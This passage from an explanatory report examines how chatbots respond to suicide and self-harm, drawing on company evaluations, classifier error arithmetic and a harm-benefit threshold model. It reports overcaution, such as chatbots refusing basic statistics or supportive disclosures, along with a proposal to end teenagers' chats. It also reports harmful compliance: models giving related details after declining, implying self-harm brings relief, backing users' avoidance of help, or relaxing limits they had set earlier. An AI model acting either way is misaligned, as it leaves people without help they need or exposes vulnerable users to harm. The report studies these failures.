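But a judge who saw only her last message might give the note 1.0 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, and safe completion would train the model to write it. The method removes the need to sort requests into two groups, but the judge still has to recognise the danger.

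Partial answers can also include too much. In its September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model tended to decline the explicit request but then give closely related practical details. Most of these replies concerned illegal drugs, and many discouraged drug use. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly to see more kinds of failure. Two months earlier, it found that Claude Opus 5's replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. Anthropic doesn't attribute either problem to safe completion, but any method that rewards a model for answering the safe part of a request also has to teach it where to stop.

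OpenAI's May 2026 account gives no separate result for safe completion, so it can't show how much the method contributed to the improvements the company reported.

### Training on difficult conversations

Developers can also train a model on conversations about suicide. Before its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, had outside experts review them, and used them to train the model and measure the results.

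Automated graders found that the updated model complied with the guides in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the August version. This cut failures by about 61%. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to produce bad answers, so neither rate applies to ordinary use.

In a comparison that OpenAI lists as covering 630 cases, clinicians also found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o. This helps check the automated graders, although clinicians disagreed with each other in about a quarter of their judgments. The 52% figure is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how often either model gave undesired answers. A fall from 40 undesired answers in 100 to about 19 would be a 52% reduction, and so would a fall from 10 to about 5.

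OpenAI estimated that non-compliant responses about self-harm and suicide fell by 65% in real conversations. It added other safeguards over the same period, so it can't attribute the whole reduction to training.

The same update raised compliance with OpenAI's desired behavior from 27% to 92% in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional reliance. Responses about self-harm improved least, probably because OpenAI had worked on them for longer and the earlier model already did fairly well. In Northeastern University's tests, safeguards for eating disorders often failed even after those for suicide had improved, which suggests that safeguards are weaker for subjects that have had less attention.

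OpenAI's October 2025 publication includes no matching figure for harmless conversations, so we can't tell from it whether the update made ChatGPT more cautious with novelists or worried friends.

### Notes that carry over between chats

Training can't help much if the woman discloses on Monday and asks for the note in a new chat on Tuesday, because the model may have no record of what she said.

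In May 2026, OpenAI described a partial solution called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT can use these notes in a later conversation when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI has trained it to respond by calming the situation, withholding details or suggesting something safer. OpenAI keeps the notes separate from the memory that personalises ordinary replies.

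OpenAI reported that safe responses in difficult suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The 39% gain is a better measure of what the notes add, because in a single conversation the model already has the earlier messages. The 50% gain probably comes mostly from training the model to use those messages.

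OpenAI didn't publish the share of safe responses before and after the change. If 50% is a relative increase, the share could have risen from 40% to 60%, which would remove a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which would remove three-quarters. On that reading, it can't have started above 67%, because a 50% increase would then take it past 100%, so ChatGPT had been mishandling at least a third of these deliberately difficult cases. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the share started at 50% or lower.

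The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can affect the user's next conversation. If a summary described a novelist's character as the novelist herself, ChatGPT might respond too cautiously the next time she asked for a farewell scene.

OpenAI also tested everyday chats and found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for most users, but mistaken summaries would affect a small minority, too few to change the average much.

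The summaries have gaps. If the first conversation contains only hints and the system misses them, there will be nothing to carry over. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time, which its announcement doesn't specify, and a user can switch to another company's chatbot. The summaries may also give users more reason to hide distress, since disclosing it in one conversation can restrict the answers they get in later ones.

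### The part played by the system prompt

Anthropic publishes test results with and without the Claude.ai system prompt, so readers can estimate the prompt's effect.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported results without the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages that involved clear risk, and refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests on the same subject. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 78% and the older Opus 4.1 56%. These tests also check whether a model asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

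When the models had to continue older conversations about suicide and other struggles, Opus 4.5 scored 91%, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. The newer models were evidently much better at recovering when a conversation had started badly.

The 2026 results come from system cards, the reports that developers publish about the testing of new models. Anthropic reported the first two rows below in June (Anthropic, 2026) and the others in September. Each percentage is the share of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm in which the model behaved appropriately.

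| Model | Without system prompt | With Claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% |

For these tests, Anthropic's policy experts write a simulated user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays the user. In September, the model under test passed a conversation only if it behaved appropriately throughout. A score of 60% therefore means it failed 40% of conversations, each of which could have as few as one bad reply. The failure rate may also be different for ordinary users.

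In June, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in how Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. Without the prompt, Fable 5 scored 58% (±14 points), compared with 70% (±13 points) for the earlier Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer restrictions, scored 54% on the same test.

The expert reviews are better evidence of a decline. Anthropic's policy experts judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall than both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. It more often suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm, a practice Anthropic describes as clinically contested and not shown to reduce the urge. It was also more likely than Mythos Preview to introduce a diagnosis that the user hadn't mentioned. It still sometimes described self-harm as an effective way to cope or supported a user's decision to avoid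 professional help. But it responded better to hopelessness, acknowledging the feeling without agreeing that nothing would ever change.

Anthropic rewrote parts of the system prompt to address these problems. The new version reduced unrequested diagnoses and suggestions of substitutes, and partly reduced support for avoiding help. It had less effect on descriptions of self-harm as effective, which Anthropic said it might need to address in training.

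The same weakness remained in Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that the model sometimes implied that self-harm could bring relief, supported users' fears about seeking help, and gave slightly too much weight to their bad experiences with crisis services. The replies containing these statements always discouraged self-harm and recommended human support. Anthropic added an instruction not to describe self-harm as effective, even when the user does, but this again helped only partly.

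Clinicians might reasonably disagree about some of this. A person who self-injures may already know that it brings short-term relief, and a chatbot that doesn't acknowledge this could seem evasive. Anthropic's scores measure agreement with its own policy, and its system cards don't report whether following that policy leaves people better off.

Other changes in Fable 5.1 are more clearly improvements. It was more likely to ask directly about suicidal thoughts and to distinguish them from an urge to self-injure. It also avoided promising that crisis lines would never contact emergency services. Some do, so such a promise could mislead a caller.

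The prompt raised Fable 5's score by 38 percentage points and Fable 5.1's by 34, far too much to be due to chance. Goel and colleagues' clinician protocol also greatly improved replies without retraining the model, so written instructions can evidently make a large difference.

Anthropic also tested whether the prompt made Fable 5.1 refuse harmless single requests about suicide and self-harm. The model refused 0.45% of them with the prompt, or about one in 220, compared with none without it. The improvement justifies this small increase, although the test counted only refusals and would not detect answers that were stilted or unnecessarily guarded.

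The larger weakness is that this prompt is used only in Anthropic's own app. A company that builds a companion chatbot on Claude writes its own instructions, which may not mention suicide. Anthropic encourages such companies to add comparable safeguards, but users may not know whether they have.

### Why the companies' scores can't be compared

Scores are safer to compare within one system card than across cards, because Anthropic revises its tests between reports. For example, Fable 5's score with the system prompt rose from 96% in the June card to 100% in the September card, which Anthropic attributes to routine updates to the evaluation. The drop from 86% for Opus 4.5 in December 2025 to 60% for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, both without a system prompt, may therefore partly reflect changes to the test.

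Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9, so the figures for Fable 5.1 no longer describe the company's newest model.

OpenAI uses different tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on safe completion with challenging prompts, safe completion for users under 18, and mental health conversations with simulated adversarial users. The October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), adds MentalHealthBench. OpenAI published a later card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17.

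Both companies use simulated users, but each chooses its own test cases and decides what counts as a good reply. Comparing OpenAI's 91% in October 2025 with Anthropic's 94% in September 2026 therefore can't show which company's model is safer. The models were also released almost a year apart.

A shared test would help in comparing different companies' models. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It covers everyday stress, relationships and helping someone else, because most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies. Outsiders can use it to test other companies' models, though OpenAI had a large part in deciding which responses score well. *DistressBench* is more useful for comparing how companies' models respond to suicide and self-harm, because it tested models from several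 developers on the same cases.

### How many alarms are false?

A classifier's risk score triggers an action when it passes a threshold. Two rates describe how well the classifier works: sensitivity, the share of at-risk users it flags, and specificity, the share of other users it does not flag.

Take a million users and the 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users write about suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 people, who count as "at risk" in this example. Assume that the classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, which would be impressive for such a difficult task. It flags 1,425 of the 1,500 and misses 75. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. The general formula is:

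share of flagged users at risk = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

Here b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The result is 1,425 / 11,410, or 12.5%, so only one flagged user in eight is at risk, even though the classifier classifies 99% of people correctly. False alarms outnumber correct ones because far more users are not at risk than at risk.

OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The 95% and 99% figures here are assumptions.

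A developer can set a stricter threshold, but the classifier will then miss more people. The rates in the last two rows are also invented.

| Sensitivity and specificity | At-risk users missed | False alarms | Share of flagged users at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 99% | 75 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 80% and 99.9% | 300 | about 1,000 | 55% |
| 50% and 99.99% | 750 | about 100 | 88% |

The best threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. The top row has seven false alarms for every real one. Acting on them does more good than harm only if the average benefit to a person at risk is more than seven times the average harm to someone flagged by mistake.

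A crisis banner probably meets that condition, because someone who doesn't need it can ignore it. Anthropic deliberately shows one for fictional scenarios about suicide as well as for possible suicidal thoughts. The banner's resources cover more than 170 countries. The downside may grow if people see banners so often that they stop noticing them. Anthropic's account doesn't include how many people used the resources, so the benefit is uncertain too.

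Blocking the conversation does much more harm. Nearly 10,000 people in every million would lose a conversation by mistake, and the 1,425 people at risk would lose theirs too. Some of those at risk might feel abandoned, as Tang and colleagues' participants did when a model refused to continue, so even a correct alarm can lead to harm. Blocking only the dangerous part of a reply avoids most of this harm because the model can keep talking with the user.

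Moving the conversation to a safer model is a middle option. The user may notice just a slight change in tone, but the switch helps only if the other model is better with people in crisis.

Some users will also set off more false alarms than others. A bereaved parent, a crisis counsellor or someone who survived an attempt years ago may write about suicide often and trigger the classifier each time. Some people this example counts as false alarms may also need help, because they have suicidal thoughts but haven't written about a plan or intent.

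None of the company publications discussed here measures how much a false alarm harms the person who receives it. Without that measurement, a developer can calculate the number of errors at each threshold but has to guess which threshold does the least harm.

### Contacting someone the user trusts

A call to a relative may help a distressed user more than any banner. OpenAI had earlier considered opt-in contacts, and by May 2026 it described its systems as "connecting people with someone they trust when needed". It gave no figures on how often this happened or how it turned out.

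With seven false alarms for every real one, most automatic calls would be mistaken. A daughter might have to explain to a frightened father that she was writing a short story. If the alarm was correct, the call would reveal something she might never have chosen to tell him. It could also endanger her if he was violent, or if her messages revealed something else he would punish her for.

Letting users choose the contact in advance partly answers this objection. The woman could name her sister and leave out her husband. The message could ask the sister to get in touch but not quote the conversation, and ChatGPT could tell the woman before sending it. She should also be able to change her mind about the contact, although a developer would have to decide whether to allow this during a crisis.

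Consent doesn't prevent false alarms, however. Suppose that 10% of a million users have named a contact and that they face the same risk as everyone else. The classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would trigger about 140 justified messages and 1,000 mistaken ones. If trained reviewers read each flagged conversation first, confirmed 90% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, they would send about 130 justified messages and 50 mistaken ones.

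That is far better, but strangers would have read more than 1,100 private conversations, most of them with people who were not at risk by this measure. Companies could limit what reviewers read and how long they keep it, and tell users about the review when they sign up. Some people would still be less candid if they knew an employee might read what they wrote.

If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users wrote about suicidal planning or intent at the 2025 rate, the same classifier would flag 13.7 million of them every week. Reviewing all of them at five minutes each would also take about 28,500 people working 40 hours a week. OpenAI could review far fewer cases by setting a stricter threshold or reviewing only users who have chosen a contact, but it would then miss more people in danger.

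Varadarajan and colleagues found reluctance about escalation, so the people who most need a trusted contact may be the least likely to name one. It might help to ask for a contact when the user is calm. Clinicians who write safety plans already ask patients whom they would contact, and a chatbot could ask something similar when a user first mentions a difficult period.

A handoff to a crisis counsellor raises fewer privacy problems when the user decides whether to accept it. Someone flagged by mistake can decline without anyone else learning about the flag. Anthropic's banner already offers the option of chatting with a trained professional, which may be easier than making a phone call, but the user still has to take that step alone. In a warmer handoff, the chatbot would ask whether the user wanted to talk to someone now and offer to pass on what they had already written, so that they wouldn't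 have to start again. This would require a counsellor to be available at that moment.

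## Is there a clear threshold between support and harmful compliance?

A classifier's threshold controls when a banner appears or a reviewer steps in, but the model also has to decide what to write. No single level of risk separates a supportive response from harmful compliance, because the right level depends on what the user has asked for. A model should withhold some very dangerous content if there is almost any chance that the user is suicidal, but it should usually provide other content unless it has good reason to worry.

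### Weighing harm against benefit

Imagine that many people send a chatbot the same message. The model can't tell them apart, so it has to choose one answer for all of them. Let p be the chance that a sender is at risk, H the harm of providing the content to someone at risk, and B the benefit of providing it to anyone else. Providing it does more good than harm only if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

Rearranging this gives the level that the risk must stay below:

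p < B / (B + H)

Only the ratio of H to B matters. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%, and it falls as the harm grows.

If H is 999 times B for detailed information that could help someone end their life, the threshold is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users wrote about suicidal planning or intent, so a user picked at random would already be over the threshold. People who ask for this information are probably at much higher risk. To get it, a user would have to convince the model that the chance they were at risk was below 0.1%, and hardly anything they could type would do that. The model should therefore withhold the information from nearly everyone, including the many people who ask for harmless reasons.

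Whether a model should write a goodbye letter for a short story can depend on context. If H is only 4 times B, the threshold is 1 in 5, or 20%. If 5% of the people who make this request with no other sign of distress are at risk, the model should write the letter. If the user has also mentioned something that is three times as common among people at risk, the chance rises to about 14%, still below the threshold. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to about 32%, and the model should not write it.

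These values are all invented, and none of the studies described here measured H or B for any kind of content. Some people would object that no amount of help for novelists can outweigh a death, which would make H infinite. The threshold would then be zero for every request that could contribute to a death, however slightly, and the model would have to refuse everyone who asked for the note about the cat. The objection is a better argument for setting H very high for a few kinds of content.

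### What the formula leaves out

The formula allows only two choices, providing the content or withholding it. A model can also give a partial answer, which is the idea behind safe completion. Suppose a partial answer keeps 80% of the benefit and only 10% of the harm. With H at 4 times B, the single threshold becomes two:

| Chance that the user is at risk | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | Full |
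| From about 5% to 67% | Partial |
| Above 67% | None of the requested content |

A partial answer is the best choice over most of the middle range, where the model is least sure about the user, but it is much less useful for the most dangerous information. When H is 999 times B, the same partial answer would do more harm than good at any risk above 0.8%, so the model would have to leave out nearly everything dangerous.

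The easy availability of information justifies a looser rule only if it reduces the harm of answering (H) more than the benefit (B). Availability reduces H because someone at risk could find the material anyway, which is why people often argue that withholding it is pointless. But it also reduces B, because the novelist could find the material too. If both fall by half, the threshold stays the same.

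Refusing can also hurt people at risk. If refusing does them harm R, the threshold becomes B / (B + H − R), as long as R is smaller than H. If H is 4 times B and R is twice B, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. R depends on how abruptly the model refuses. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* suggests that developers may have overcorrected towards caution, citing a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content.

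The formula also leaves out autonomy. Adults have a claim to information about their own bodies and lives, even when someone else thinks they would be better off without it. This claim is weaker in an acute crisis, when a person may want something they would not want a week later, and stronger when the wish is settled and the person has thought about it for a long time. A chatbot can rarely tell these cases apart from a few messages.

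### Borderline requests

Most people who ask for help with a goodbye are leaving a job, moving away or losing someone, so a request for a farewell letter usually starts with a low p. The letter contains no dangerous information, but it may bring a suicidal person closer to acting. If the woman in the earlier example asked for a letter to her sister, a partial answer could help her describe how bad things have been since the spring. She would still be writing to someone she trusts, and her sister would have a reason to call.

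Fiction about suicide is harder, because the same text can serve a novelist and a person in crisis equally well. Common Sense Media's *Claude*, an assessment by a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, makes the general point that presenting something as fiction doesn't change how a person could use it. In an example on a different subject, Anthropic reports that when a tester asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a scene in a novel about a deceptive phone call to voters, the model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, because the script would work just as well outside the novel. By the same reasoning, a model could write a scene in which a sister opens a letter and describe her reaction without supplying a complete letter that someone could copy out, though the draft would be slightly less useful to the novelist.

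Questions about self-injury often have both a harmless reading and a worrying one. Someone who asks how to hide scars may have stopped hurting themselves years ago and want to wear short sleeves at a wedding, or may be a teenager hiding new injuries from her parents. When Common Sense Media put this question to Claude, the model gave detailed advice and only then asked whether the scars came from self-harm. That was the right question, but it came too late to affect the advice. Asking first takes a few seconds, and the user's reply can make either reading much more likely. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 also sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, across several subjects.

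A question about medication may come from someone who is anxious, in pain or caring for a parent. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots a set of questions, including one about obtaining a prescription medicine. In the companies' apps, Claude and Gemini answered it every time, ChatGPT 49% of the time and Llama 13%. In the paper's example of a direct answer, the chatbot tells the user to see a doctor or psychiatrist, who can assess what they need. Someone who receives a refusal misses that advice, so the safest reply to this request may also be the most helpful one.

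Another question in the set asks whether suicide can ever be justified, and the person asking is plainly in despair. The Claude, Grok and Llama apps answered directly 3% of the time, the ChatGPT app 34% and the Gemini app 52%. These figures don't show what the chatbots said, and a reply that argued gently against suicide could count as direct. A philosophy student with no personal stake might ask the same question, and deserves a real discussion.

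Some people who raise the subject are dying, and in some countries and American states, terminally ill adults can legally ask a doctor to help them die. The formula is hard to apply here because people disagree about whether helping such a person learn their options is a harm. A model can explain what the law allows, describe palliative care and suggest talking to the medical team, without giving practical details. It should also ask how the person is coping, since someone with a terminal illness can be depressed too.

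### Fixed rules, judgement and harm reduction

The case for fixed rules is strongest when the threshold is very low. If the threshold is 0.1% and no plausible message could bring p below it, estimating p for each user is pointless and gives users a chance to talk the model into a mistake. A fixed rule also treats everyone alike and lets outsiders check whether the model followed it. Askell and colleagues, who generally prefer judgement, accept this argument for severe harms.

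Common Sense Media wants a much broader rule for teenagers. Its testers used Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic doesn't allow minors in its app. They concluded that the most responsible course is for Claude to refuse to engage or end the chat when it has substantial evidence that a user is a teenager. They reasoned that good advice about a personal struggle depends on context. A chatbot lacks a friend's knowledge of the person and a doctor's knowledge of their history, and its advice tends to be too direct or too generic.

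This is a reasonable description of what chatbots lack, but closing the chat could leave a teenager in crisis with nobody. Such a rule would also prevent some of the behaviour that Common Sense Media praises in the same assessment. When a tester said they couldn't find joy in anything, Claude connected this with earlier signs of distress, asked directly about self-harm, and asked whether they had talked to a parent, doctor or counsellor. Requiring a handoff to a person before the chat ends would better address both concerns.

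Judgement in context has an advantage over fixed rules when people express distress in ways that no rule-writer anticipated. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, who explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of danger, and later wrote only in that code. The company's risk classifier missed it, but the chat model understood and offered crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues also argue that someone who mentions suicidal thoughts from years ago may need an ordinary conversation instead of a crisis script. The coded messages illustrate what a system that only matches words will miss, but one good example can't show how often the model succeeds, and most of the team works for Slingshot AI.

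A model's judgement fails when it lacks context or doesn't hold to its own conclusions. Common Sense Media found that Claude could refuse a question from a tester who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, then answer it in a new chat. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, but Anthropic's reviewers still found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation.

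Harm reduction accepts that a person may not stop a dangerous behaviour today and tries to make it less dangerous in the meantime. Services for people who use drugs have worked this way for decades. Applied to self-injury, the argument is that a refusal does nothing for someone who will hurt themselves tonight whatever the chatbot writes, whereas advice on wound care might prevent a serious infection and keep them talking. In the formula, H would be negative for that advice. Means restriction similarly makes a crisis less dangerous without waiting for the suicidal thoughts to end.

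Anthropic takes the opposite view on self-injury. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model at times "veered into over-provision of details" by suggesting substitutes for self-harm or advising on harm reduction. It objected to both because research hasn't shown that they reduce incidents of self-harm. A supporter could reply that harm reduction aims to make each incident less damaging, so the number of incidents is the wrong measure. But a clinician who offers such advice has usually assessed the patient and can follow up, while a chatbot may give the same details to someone who has never hurt themselves and could be harmed by them. The case for harm reduction is therefore weaker for a chatbot than for a clinic. It is also weaker for substitutes that still involve discomfort than for first aid or the coping skills taught in dialectical behaviour therapy.

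Developers combine these approaches. Anthropic relies mainly on judgement, but after testing Opus 5 it added some fairly fixed instructions to its app's system prompt. The model was not to name methods of suicide or self-harm, or to suggest techniques that involve physical discomfort. Anthropic reported that the prompt meaningfully reduced the unwanted detail.

### Do chatbots draw the line where clinicians would?

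Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues tested whether chatbots become more careful as the risk increases. They wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked 13 psychiatrists and psychologists to rate each from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high risk). According to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries*, the clinicians judged how likely someone was to use the answer to enable suicide rather than for another purpose. These ratings are close to p in the formula, though they leave out how much harm the answer would do.

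The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times and counted how often each chatbot answered directly. They published the results in August 2025 but had tested models from 2024, so the figures are out of date. None of the chatbots answered the very-high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. Between those levels, the answers didn't consistently follow the risk. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions 78% of the time and low-risk ones 73%. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming'* reported that Claude answered high-risk questions 69% of the time and Gemini 20%. Gemini's refusals had little to do with risk, because it also declined to give basic statistics such as which state has the highest suicide rate.

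Other early research has similar findings. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* found that in four studies, chatbots matched clinicians reasonably well when suicide risk was very high or very low, but not when it was in between. In one of these studies, three older chatbots rated the most acute cases too low and the least acute too high.

The newest results are better. In March 2026, Cantor and colleagues, including McBain, put the same 30 questions to newer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. They tested each model in its company's app and through a developer interface with no system prompt, and collected 30,000 replies. The table gives the share of replies that answered directly, averaged over the five models.

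| Risk, as rated by clinicians | Questions | In the apps | Through a developer interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 | 99% | 100% |
| Low | 5 | 98% | 100% |
| Medium | 10 | 71% | 87% |
| High | 5 | 48% | 80% |
| Very high | 6 | 5% | 25% |

On average, the apps now give direct answers less often at each step up from low risk, a pattern the 2024 models didn't show. But the apps differ widely. Claude's answered directly 86% of the time at medium risk, 61% at high risk and never at very high risk. Gemini's rate barely changed between medium risk (89%) and high risk (85%), then fell to 14% at very high risk. Versions of the same model can also differ. When Stamatis and colleagues ran the questions on three versions of GPT-5 through a developer interface, direct answers fell from 62% at medium risk to 34% at high risk in the original version, but rose from 69% to 79% in GPT-5.1.

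Responses also depend on how people reach the model. Claude answered one very-high-risk question every time through the developer interface and never in the app. A company could defend looser limits for developers by arguing that fewer of them are at risk, but developers build products for other people. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who confides in a video game character. Developers who add their own instructions probably get results somewhere between the two columns.

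Chatbots that give fewer direct answers aren't always safer. In one medium-risk question, a user discloses suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, so a direct answer is supportive. Grok's app never gave one in 100 attempts, although the same model always did through the developer interface. Ash answered none of the high-risk or very-high-risk questions directly, which its makers present as well-judged caution, but it also answered only 5% of the very-low-risk ones directly. Direct answers can also be mixed responses. In Cantor and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions came with a referral to help.

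### Why clinicians disagree

A chatbot can match clinicians' judgement only if the clinicians largely agree with one another. In OpenAI's 2025 reviews, they reached the same conclusion about a reply 71 to 77% of the time. That sounds fairly high, but two people who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the scale from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1) used for *DistressBench*, corrects for this:

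kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If OpenAI's clinicians had rated half of the replies desirable, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and their observed agreement of 71 to 77% would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI didn't publish the share of replies rated desirable.

For *DistressBench*, Rein and colleagues report that clinicians agreed on 83.4% of their judgements about whether a reply met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.640. Chance agreement must therefore have been about 54%:

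(0.834 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.64

In other words, the clinicians achieved about 64% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. The clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time about whether a reply contained a disclaimer, more than on anything else, but the kappa was only 0.274. Hardly any replies had a disclaimer, so chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement.

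Some of the real disagreement came from unclear instructions. Clinicians agreed least often, 75.1% of the time, about whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. Agreement was slightly lower when users stated their distress openly, so subtle messages don't explain the disagreement. Rein and colleagues concluded that their guidelines hadn't specified whether a reply must explicitly acknowledge the danger or only act on it. A developer can settle that question in one sentence. Clinicians agreed more often, 89.5% of the time, about crisis resources, where they only had to check whether particular content was there.

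The same clinicians' kappa fell almost to zero when they judged whether a reply was safe or fit to send. The narrow questions used by Bentley and colleagues produced much better agreement. Narrow questions make a test more reliable, but someone still has to decide which of them matter and what to do when a reply passes some and fails others.

Clearer instructions may not remove all the disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists with similar training used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 replies on eight aspects of quality. The reliability of their scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and most about suicide and self-harm, even though the safety limits were clearer for suicide and self-harm.

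Some of the psychiatrists were also consistently stricter than others, by an average of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The paper suggests that they differed in how much clinical risk they would tolerate and how directive they thought a model should be. There were only three raters, so the size of the gaps may reflect these individuals more than psychiatrists in general.

The formula shows how two experts who see the same facts can differ in this way. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance that a user is at risk. One considers the harm 4 times as great as the benefit, so her threshold is 20% and she would provide the content. The other considers it 19 times as great, so his threshold is 5% and he would withhold it. Better detection of risk wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about the risk. Averaging their ratings would give the developer a threshold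 between the two, which neither expert recommended.
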